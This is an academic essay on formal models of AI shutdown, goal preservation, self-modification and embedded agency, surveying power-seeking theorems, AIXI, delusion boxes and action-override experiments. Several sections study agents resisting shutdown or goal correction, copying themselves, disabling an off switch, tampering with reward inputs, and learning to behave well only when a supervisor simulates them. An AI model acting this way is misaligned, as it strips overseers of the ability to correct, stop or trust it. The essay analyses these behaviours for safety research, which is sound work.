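A majority lasts only if the list grows in a certain way, for instance if every discovery on the left comes with a matching one on the right. Someone could have evidence for this without being able to list the discoveries. If two laboratories have similar staff and equipment, we can reasonably expect them to make similar numbers of discoveries, though a proof would need a more exact match.

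Another repair defines goals on features of outcomes. A reward function of the form

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_d f_d(s)

assigns a value to a new state as soon as anyone can measure its features, and a modeller can permute the weights w while the list of states grows. It also deals with redescription, because apples and pears with the same features get the same reward. But the number of outcomes then matters much less. Suppose the features are speed and strength, and each goal cares about only one of them. The left branch has an outcome with speed 3 and strength 1. The right has one with 2 and 2 and another with 1 and 3. The speed goal favours left and the strength goal favours right, so the branches tie despite the right's extra outcome. A hundred discoveries on the left with speed 2 and strength 2 would change nothing, while a single one with strength 4 would win over the strength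 goal.

However, the list of features is still fixed. Someone in 1265 might have foreseen from hardness and length that a screwdriver could prise open a lid or tip a spear, but they would not have listed electrical conductivity.

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule for updating beliefs when the set of states grows. They define a state as a complete assignment of consequences to acts, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, by splitting each old state in two. Under their rule, the old states keep their relative probabilities. If an agent gave two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and then gives newly discovered states a total of 0.5, the old ones fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The rule does not determine how much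 probability the new states should get.

The rule can also look wrong when the discovery is itself evidence. Someone who hears noises in the attic may think owls and mice equally likely, then learn that the house has snakes, which eat mice. Mice should now seem less likely relative to owls. A defender could reply that the rule covers only becoming aware of a possibility, and that this person has then also learned from it in the ordinary way.

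The greater limitation here is that Karni and Vierø's agent does not expect its awareness to grow. The theory describes how the agent revises its beliefs after a discovery, but the agent has no reason to seek one. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) allows the agent to anticipate consequences it cannot yet describe and to attach a utility to them. The choice between the two branches would then depend partly on that utility. Two agents that rank every known outcome the same way might choose differently, one going right because it dreads the unknown and the other going left because the unknown appeals to it. We cannot determine which attitude is more common by swapping rewards among the known outcomes.

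## Shutdown as a state of the environment

Most of the examples so far allow a running agent many outcomes and treat shutdown as one. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a single terminal state. Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle in any of four such states, one of which is shutdown, and their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown is then best for one goal in four. The only property of shutdown that affects this calculation is the number of states it takes up.

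### Dreamland

Thorstad reverses the count by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three other outcomes, the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 12/15, or 80 per cent, of goals. In the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues, three dream states are enough to reverse the count. As long as the agent can also stay put in each of them, Dreamland contains a copy of the right room, plus the extra option of staying in the state where the agent arrives. Proposition 6.9 then favours Dreamland over either room.

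This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorems to predict that agents will resist shutdown. If they accept the result, most agents would go to Dreamland to count sheep, and designers could remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. A danger that is so easy to remove cannot support an argument that AI threatens humanity.

The best reply is that an agent outside Dreamland can usually count sheep too. In Thorstad's model, the dream states exist only in Dreamland, but an internal process takes place in the agent's memory, which it has everywhere. If the agent can keep its surroundings unchanged while it counts, staying outside offers a copy of everything in Dreamland and more, so staying outside is again best for most goals. An agent counting sheep is also still running. If its overseers can switch it off from there, shutdown is again one of thirteen outcomes and is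 best for only one goal in thirteen.

One could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the dream states equally. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to this view. Dreamland would then have one chance in four of being best, just like the shutdown state it replaced. But if a dozen states can count as one, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

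A defender could answer that the goals people give to machines, such as delivering parcels, distinguish between many things a running agent might do but not between one sheep and the next. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, and the orbit gives a preference for the seventh sheep over the eighth as much weight as any other. Suppose a share q of goals rank the dream states independently and the rest value them all alike. Dreamland is then best for a share 0.8q + 0.25(1−q) of goals, which is a majority only if q is above 5/11. We can't tell whether q is that high without knowing something about the goals.

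Thorstad makes a related point with a goal that assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to any other state in the eight-state world. Its orbit has 1,680 members, and shutdown has strictly the best long-run average in only 321 of them. This doesn't imply that an agent with this goal got it by luck, for the same reason that he objects to drawing learned goals uniformly at random. A longer list of crimes that Thorstad could commit against an old lady hardly makes him less likely to help her across the street. Similarly, adding more sheep to Dreamland would not make a well-trained agent more likely to count them. How much this reasoning should reassure us depends on how well training works, which the theorems do not model.

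### What happens after a real shutdown

When someone switches off a warehouse robot, the parcels stay where they are until a person or another machine moves them. To represent this, a model needs states (x, w), where x is the agent's status, on or off, and w is the state of the rest of the world. Once the agent is off, all actions have the same effect, so shutting down at a given moment leads to exactly one visit distribution, in which the world carries on without the agent. A running agent can produce a copy of that distribution if it can idle and let the world take the same course. Swapping (on, w) with (off, w) for each w along the way turns one distribution into the other.

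If a goal concerns only the world, (on, w) and (off, w) have the same reward. Staying on is then at least as good as shutting down for *every* such goal, and better whenever the agent can improve on what would happen without it, so there is no need to count goals. This is stronger than anything in the theorems, but it requires idling to have the same effects as being off, which may not hold. For example, a robot that idles in an aisle may block it, and one that refuses to shut down may prompt its owners to close the warehouse.

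The timing of shutdown matters too. Suppose the agent can put the world into any of ten arrangements, each of which then lasts whether the agent is on or off. That makes twenty outcomes. If goals rank all twenty independently, immediate shutdown is best for only one goal in twenty, because it leaves the world in its present arrangement, but shutting down at some point is best for half. If goals concern only the arrangement, nine in ten give the agent a reason to put off shutdown until it has finished, and none gives it a reason to object afterwards. (If people might undo its work, it has a reason to stay on and guard it.)

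Pac-Man has a similar structure. Turner and colleagues describe a "game over" state that shows the final configuration, so each configuration in which the player can die has its own. A player who escapes the ghost now can still die somewhere else later. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that average-optimal players tend not to die immediately, which is all the paper concludes about Pac-Man, but it does not imply that they tend to survive.

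Shutdown may also be temporary. Suppose that at each step there is a probability r that somebody restarts the machine, with its program and goal intact, at the point where it shut down. Corollary 6.14 no longer covers shutdown, because the agent cannot stay there forever. Nor does the POWER half of Proposition 6.9, because shutdown now leads back to the starting point. What the agent loses is time. Compared with carrying on at once, everything it does after the restart is worth a fraction

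rγ / (1 − γ(1−r))

of what it would have been. With r = 0.1, this is about 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and 0.91 at γ = 0.99. The conjecture about gathering power concerns far-sighted agents, but these are the agents that lose least from a temporary shutdown. An agent that maximises its long-run average loses nothing.

If a second copy of the agent pursues the same goal elsewhere, switching off the first need not put any state of the world out of reach. The terminal state is then "every copy off", and switching off one copy doesn't reach it. An agent could therefore protect its goal by making copies, without resisting shutdown. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-ten chance of being shut down, the chance that all three are shut down is one in a thousand.

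Suppose the owners instead replace the agent with a system that will bring about X or Y with equal probability, while the agent, if left on, could bring about A, B or C for certain. None of the agent's options is a copy of this lottery, so Theorem 6.13 does not apply. But we can still swap the rewards of X and A, and those of Y and B. The average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one, so whenever shutdown is better before the swap, staying on is better after it. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown.

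That calculation treats the replacement's results as unrelated to the agent's goal. But if a water-purifying system's goal is clean water, and its owners want to replace it with a newer one that purifies more, the system does best to let them.

### Who decides what the states are

Many of these answers depend on how the modeller describes the states. A forum commenter called ofer, who also raised the objection about logging every action, argued that POWER therefore depends on arbitrary modelling choices. In a reply called *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner imagined someone claiming that the ghost in Pac-Man really leads to five googolplex terminal states that merely look alike. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He agreed that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

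But he considers it a false claim about a real machine. A trained policy takes inputs in one format, such as game screens or camera images, and produces outputs in another, such as numbers sent to motors. Those formats and the way the world works together determine the states, the actions and the transition function.

In a comment on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Adam objected that this only moves the choice to the design of the interface. For example, Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then not count as seeking power. Adam thought that the need for good performance rules out such a coarse description, while the need for simplicity rules out ofer's log. Turner replied that we can consider each interface that designers might supply,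 choose a distribution over goals for each, and see what the theory predicts. He thought it plausible that the predictions would not differ much in practice.

Turner's argument rules out the five googolplex ghosts and gives a test for Dreamland, whose states count separately only if the agent's inputs distinguish them. It does not settle how to model shutdown. A "game over" screen is an input to a program that is still running. A computer without power receives no inputs, so the input format cannot determine which state it is in. The modeller supplies both the terminal state and the reward that the agent supposedly keeps collecting there.

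The commenter ofer asked what the transition function looks like when the computer that runs the agent is down. In his post, Turner had set hardware failure aside as not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. He agreed that it complicates things, but he was fairly confident that POWER would adapt to any appropriate model. To avoid the problem, ofer proposed leaving the computer out and supposing that the agent's text appears somewhere in the world at each step. Turner answered that nothing in the world could then affect which actions the agent has, so the agent would have no power to gain or lose, and people would have no way to interfere with it.

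That seems right, and it means a theory of shutdown must include the computer in its model. Traditional models leave it out because they treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, offer an answer to ofer's question that does not need an extra state. At each step their agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its policy chooses the next action from the history so far. If no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to respond to and the interaction stops, which Martin and his co-authors call death. The probability of death after action a is whatever is missing from the probabilities of the possible percepts e:

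L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, a)

where ν is the environment. If an action can lead to two percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, it kills the agent with probability 0.1.

Semimeasures assign probabilities that can add up to less than 1. They were already part of the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight.

Martin and colleagues prove that any policy's value in such an environment equals its value in one where death is an inescapable state with a reward of 0. There is again a terminal state, but its reward is now 0 whatever the goal. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain, immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value, and will seek death if all rewards are negative.

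Subtracting the same number from every reward can thus reverse the agent's behaviour. Suppose each step alive gives a reward of 0.3 and death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to stay alive. If we subtract 1 from all rewards, each step alive gives −0.7 but death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the reward for shutdown would also fall by 1, so the agent would make the same choice as before.

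Fixing the reward for death at zero also rules out the swap, because the swap has to exchange that reward with others. The share of goals that favour death then depends on how the other rewards compare with zero. With three other outcomes whose rewards are each equally likely to be positive or negative, death is best for one goal in eight instead of one in four. It is best for practically no goals if the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for practically all if they lie between −1 and 0.

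Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that no reward is negative matters for a similar reason. If every reward were negative, the rewards from repeated visits to a state could easily add up to less than a single shutdown reward.

A fixed value of zero for shutdown suits an agent that cares only about the rewards it receives, since it receives none after shutdown. But for an agent with a goal about the world, the value of shutdown depends on what happens afterwards.

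Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. Such an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Designers would not have to specify or enforce a condition for it to obey. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. They also caution that the agents in their proofs are incomputable and that real ones may behave differently.

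AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never learn from its own death. Each time it survives a real risk, it shifts belief from the true environment towards an otherwise identical one in which it cannot die. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal weight to two environments, one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and one with no risk. If the first is the true one and the agent survives 22 steps, it will estimate the risk at the next step as about 0.9 per cent. Martin and his co-authors prove that AIXI's estimated risk along the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

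This holds only for the actions AIXI takes. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless and can go on believing that the jump would kill it. With non-negative rewards, such an agent might take more and more risks with a switch that has often failed, but keep avoiding one it has never tested.

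## Goals and hardware that the environment can change

In all the shutdown models so far, the environment can stop an agent but cannot change its goal or policy, because neither is part of the state. A modeller can include both in the state, as with the robot whose one bit of memory a magnet can flip. The agent may then face futures in which it has a different goal, and it can evaluate them by its present goal or by the goal it would have then. These evaluations often differ, and the rules of the environment do not determine which goal the agent uses.

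### Which goal judges the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give an agent complete control over its own goal. At each step t, it chooses an ordinary action together with the utility function u_{t+1} that it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. (No menu can offer every policy, because a policy is a rule for choosing from the menu, and there are always more such rules than items.)

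Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action. In the formulas, h_k is the history up to step k, and the sums run over all k from t onwards:

- hedonistic: E_π[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}(h_k) ]
- ignorant: E_π[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]
- realistic: E_re[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents use their present one throughout. The forecast E_π assumes that the present policy will make every future choice. E_re accounts for how modifications affect those choices, so only the realistic agent foresees that a changed goal will change its behaviour.

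In the paper's example, a chess program earns a reward of up to 1 per step and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, that good play averages 0.6 per step, and that an agent with no reason to play well averages 0.2. The agent can use the bug while making one more good move. The table shows how each agent values its two options.

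| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2.4 |

Theorem 14 generalises the first row. Whatever its initial goal, a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ), by adopting the constant utility function. Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications that leave its present action unchanged, so it may wreck its own circuitry by accident.

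By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal under u₁, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally under u₁. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation has a strictly lower expected u₁-utility than keeping the current policy. An optimal policy therefore rejects such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to whatever successor it does adopt.

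This result holds for every initial goal, so it needs no orbit or definition of "most". It also allows harmless changes to the goal. An agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the second condition if killing would never bring it more paperclips. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, which also have optimal policies that do modify themselves.

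The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's own choices lead to. If damage or interference makes the agent do something it did not choose, the agent may act badly from then on under its current policy.

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect what it observes next. Other agents can make this assumption false. In the earlier trust game, a partner refuses to invest with an agent that wants only money, and the agent gets 1. If the partner can read the agent's code, the agent can replace its goal with a preference for sharing, attract the investment and get 2, which is better even by its original goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument that a maximiser intelligent enough to foresee the result would never choose to alter its utility function, but "never" is too strong when others respond to that function.

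Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not always want an agent to preserve its goals. If the designers specified u₁ wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a built-in tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

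### The timing problem

Omohundro argued that agents will tend to preserve their goals because an agent that keeps pursuing a goal is more likely to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that this follows from rationality. Their argument has four premises:

1. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality, which is a matter of adopting suitable means to one's ends. It does not concern ends-rationality, which is a matter of choosing ends for good reasons.
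2. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
3. When an agent abandons a goal, any failure that results comes later, after it has stopped having the goal.
4. By then, means-rationality no longer requires the agent to do anything for the sake of that goal.

The paper discussed in the LessWrong post *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* concludes that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational at any time. In the post's example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake while she had the goal, so she never failed at a goal she had.

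The first premise rules out some natural replies. A person who gives up a goal may be making a moral mistake or harming her own well-being, but the thesis of instrumental convergence is supposed to cover agents without well-being, and it doesn't assume that there are moral facts.

Some philosophers hold that means-rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending to take that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, an agent can escape this combination by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief. On this "wide-scope" reading, giving up a goal restores coherence as well as pursuing it does. The entry reports that critics object to treating these ways out as equivalent.

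The most direct reply to Southan and colleagues is what they call the delay objection. A critic in the LessWrong discussion adapts one of their examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that it is irrational for her to decide not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary for that.

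Southan and colleagues accept this reasoning for ordinary means. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, she would be irrational then, even though she wouldn't fail until the second. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because no one can fail at a goal *by abandoning it* while still having it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not a failure has happened yet. This seems right. The second premise is about when the agent fails to take the means and the third is about when it fails to achieve the goal, but the argument needs both failures to happen at the same time.

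The exception makes sense for a goal that applies only while the agent has it. Someone who is thirsty wants water as long as the thirst lasts, and would not mind if the thirst went away. Marian, as the critic describes her, wants the wall to be blue whatever she comes to want later. When pressed in the discussion, Southan suggested that an agent could evaluate the future by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it would no longer have the goal by then. This describes a goal like thirst.

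Such a goal can be hard to turn into a rule for making decisions. Suppose Ronya expects ten offers of cake, and expects to refuse one by mistake if she keeps her goal. If she scores −1 for every refusal while she has the goal, she expects to score −1 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it, so she should drop it. If she instead scores +1 for every slice while she has the goal, she expects to score 9 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it, so she should keep it. If refusals and slices counted whether or not she still had the goal, she would keep it under either scoring.

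Another participant, Petr, thought the paper described agents that look only one step ahead, and compared its argument to Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues. Southan replied that the paper is not about hedonistic agents and doesn't predict what agents will do. He said its claim is only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and agreed that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it. Seth Herd objected that a goal is hardly a goal if it doesn't make an agent care about the outcome. Southan said he was working on another paper about this issue.

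Southan also called the paper's target narrow and granted that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to preserve its goals. One commenter argued that developers will probably build agents that evaluate the future by their present goals, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes the AI will resemble minds we already know, an assumption that instrumental convergence was not supposed to require.

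### Code that the environment can rewrite

An agent can keep its goal and still tamper with its inputs. A chess program whose goal is to receive reward has no reason to change that goal, but it has a strong reason to alter the chessboard software so that every move gives a reward of 1.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", which allows an agent to replace its observations with any others it likes. They consider four agents patterned on AIXI:

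- a reinforcement-learning agent, which seeks reward;
- a goal-seeking agent, which seeks observations showing that it has reached a fixed goal;
- a prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly;
- a knowledge-seeking agent, which seeks observations that teach it something about its environment.

The box undermines every agent on this list except the knowledge-seeking one, because it can supply the highest reward, fake evidence of success, or inputs that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box because an agent learns nothing from inputs it writes itself.

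Ring and Orseau then add what they call "mortality" by putting each agent's code in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. The reinforcement-learning agent can already get the highest reward at every step from the box, so it can gain more only by keeping its code intact for longer. Ring and Orseau find that, under reasonable circumstances, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

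This reason to survive does not depend on how many options survival leaves open. Counting terminal states would rank shutdown equal to sitting in front of the box forever, since each is a single state, but the reinforcement-learning agent strongly prefers the box. A hedonistic agent that has set its utility to 1 might also try to survive by any means, or it might not care about being switched off. Everitt and colleagues do not specify when each would happen. It presumably depends on whether the agent expects utility to keep accumulating after shutdown.

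In Everitt and colleagues' model, only the agent can modify itself. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, consider an agent that its environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and memory. In simplified notation, with discounting left out, the value of a program π after history h is

V(π, h) = E[ u(h′) + V(π′, h′) ]

where h′ is the history one step later and π′ is whatever program the environment has left in the agent's place. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. This combines two older ideas. Shane Legg's universal intelligence measure scores an agent that stands outside its environment, and Stuart Russell's bounded optimality asks for the best program that a given machine can run.

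The utility function u represents the preferences of whoever is judging the program, and it need not match any goal written in the program. Suppose the magnet lies on the only path to a fork, with the door on one side and the charger on the other. If the robot's initial goal is the door, the magnet flips the bit that stores this goal, and the robot ends up at the charger. A designer who wants the robot to reach the door should therefore set its initial goal to the charger. The best initial program has a goal that looks wrong, and it does well because the environment changes that goal.

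An agent that rewrites itself also has to predict how its successor will behave. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that approve a modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. Logical limits on self-reference make this difficult. A system with too much power to reason about itself can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad modifications, while one with too little may be unable to approve obviously good ones. Theorem 16 avoids this difficulty because its agent already knows what every modification would do.

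### Something overrides the agent's actions

An environment can also leave the agent's program alone and change what the agent does. A supervisor may grab the controls, or a damaged motor may fail to carry out a command. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function to an MDP to represent such cases:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, it is π(a | s). The override can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action for the present state, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it proceed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram of this model to show that the agent sees the state, but not the modification, when it decides.

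Langlois and Everitt compare four learning algorithms, which differ in what they do with the action that actually happened:

- Q-learning estimates the value of each executed action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the *best* action available in the next state. It never asks whether an override would block that best action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that its own policy would pick, ignoring any override.
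- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens.
- Evolution strategies try out many policies and favour those that earn the most total reward.

In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies all search for the same policies. When the environment can override the agent's actions, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the environment without overrides, while evolution strategies search for the best policy for the environment with them. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for any override of the present action, and in some environments no policy satisfies its equations. Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa when the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. The proofs also require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely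 often, which an override may prevent.

One experiment tests oversight that uses simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 per cent of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

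The table shows what each algorithm learned in this environment and in two small grid worlds. The average rewards follow from the payoffs above.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
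| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent that chose the real task would average 1.8. The supervisor repeatedly catches Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, but they never learn to avoid it. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well when the supervisor simulates it, but exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be the best to have, because their behaviour shows the overseer that the reward is flawed.

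In the off-switch grid, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first makes a detour to disable the switch. Suppose that reaching the goal directly is worth 1, reaching it by the detour is worth 0.81, and the supervisor stops half of all direct attempts. An agent that allows for interruptions disables the switch, because it values the direct route at only 0.5. A Q-learning agent leaves the switch alone, because it still values the direct route at 1. When the supervisor stops it, the executed action is "stay", so the agent lowers its estimate for staying, not for moving forward.

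Ignoring changes to its actions also hurts the agent in the whisky grid. Moving over a bottle earns a small reward but makes many later actions random, so the agent has more trouble reaching its goal. Q-learning ignores this randomness, as it ignores interruptions, and moves over the bottle. Earlier researchers had explained such differences by whether an algorithm learns on-policy, from its own current policy, or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict the results, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

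Designers can get the behaviour they want in both grids if they control which actions the algorithm records. If they log the action that the agent *intended* after drinking, the effects of the whisky become part of the transition function, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only when the override depends on no part of the policy except its choice in the current state. Logging intended actions in the off-switch grid would teach Q-learning to account for interruptions, which would give it a reason to disable the switch. Anyone applying a power-seeking theorem to that grid can therefore use either of two MDPs, one with the interruptions in its transition function and one without. The choice of what to log determines which MDP predicts Q-learning's behaviour, even though the grid, the reward and the supervisor are the same in both.

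## Agents that are smaller than the world they are part of

A modeller outside an environment can compare every policy an agent might follow there, but an agent computed by that environment cannot. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain this difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him.

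Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She will take one action, and which one she takes is a fact about that world like any other, so it is unclear what "the result of the other action" refers to. She is also smaller than the world. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses and rules them out as evidence arrives, but Emmy cannot store even one. Her thinking uses energy and takes time, during which everything else carries on. The world may also contain a copy of her, or someone who can predict her, and then it is unclear whether her decision settles one event or two. (She can change her own code as well, which raises the questions about goals discussed above.)

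### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5. The usual way to evaluate taking the $10 is to condition on that action, which means dividing by its probability. That probability is zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0".

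1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement about something false is true.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

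Neither thinking for longer nor changing the rewards corrects the mistake. If the two bills swap places, the same reasoning works with a 10 in the first half of P, and the agent takes the same action as before, because its choice depends on which action the programmer told it to take when it finds a proof. If that action were shutdown, the agent would shut down whether shutdown was worth 5 or 10. It therefore fails the retargetability condition that Turner and Tadepalli use in place of optimality.

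Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that real systems will behave like this. People take the $10, but no theory explains how an agent that knows it is part of the world can reason its way to that choice.

### AIXI and joint AIXI

AIXI, the idealised agent from the discussion of shutdown, is a precise model of an agent like Alexei. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Its hypotheses are programs that read actions and print percepts (observations and rewards). AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce the percepts so far and weights each remaining program q by 2^(−length of q), so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. For each action it could take, AIXI calculates the expected total reward up to a final step m, averaging over the percepts it might receive and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. It takes the action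 with the highest expected total.

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments contains it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions as part of the sequence to be explained. Its hypotheses generate whole histories, actions included. If ξ is the weighted average of all of them, joint AIXI predicts the next percept by

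ξ(percept | history, action) = ξ(history, action, percept) / ξ(history, action)

and plans to maximise reward under these predictions. Taking an action therefore changes its beliefs about the world, since hypotheses that expected the action gain weight. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn a very simple world, in which each percept repeats the action just taken. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps dropping below 1 by more than some fixed margin, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts so far tends to zero. Under the standard AIXI predictor, the latter probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

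No program can produce such a sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow it because their agent's behaviour also lies outside its list of hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what the agent will do and suppose that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the common belief that it fails *as an agent* remains unproved.

The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the designer rescales them to add up to exactly 1, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment on the list, whatever actions the adversary picks. They think it unlikely that this extends to environments with chance events, but that question is open. They also conjecture that joint AIXI's predictor sometimes does better than AIXI's.

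Rescaling has a side effect that matters for shutdown. Martin and colleagues model the agent's chance of dying as the missing probability. Rescaling removes that probability, so the agent becomes certain that its history will never end.

### A world bigger than any agent in it

AIXI and joint AIXI have unlimited computing power. The "big world hypothesis" is the idea that the world is too large for an agent to learn a fixed optimal solution, so it does better to keep adapting. Earlier work imposed limits on the agent by hand, such as a cap on its memory or energy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the agent's place inside the world.

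A "universal-local environment" has infinitely many positions, each holding a symbol, with all but finitely many of them blank. It is universal because it can run any algorithm, and local because one rule determines each position's next symbol from a finite neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life is an example. Each cell on an infinite grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

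An embedded agent is a finite region of this world with input cells, output cells and an internal state. One function turns the input and internal state into an output, and another updates the internal state. If the world can affect the internal state only through the input cells, this setup is equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a partially observable decision process. The usual split between agent and environment then applies, except that the agent must be finite and the environment has infinitely many possible states.

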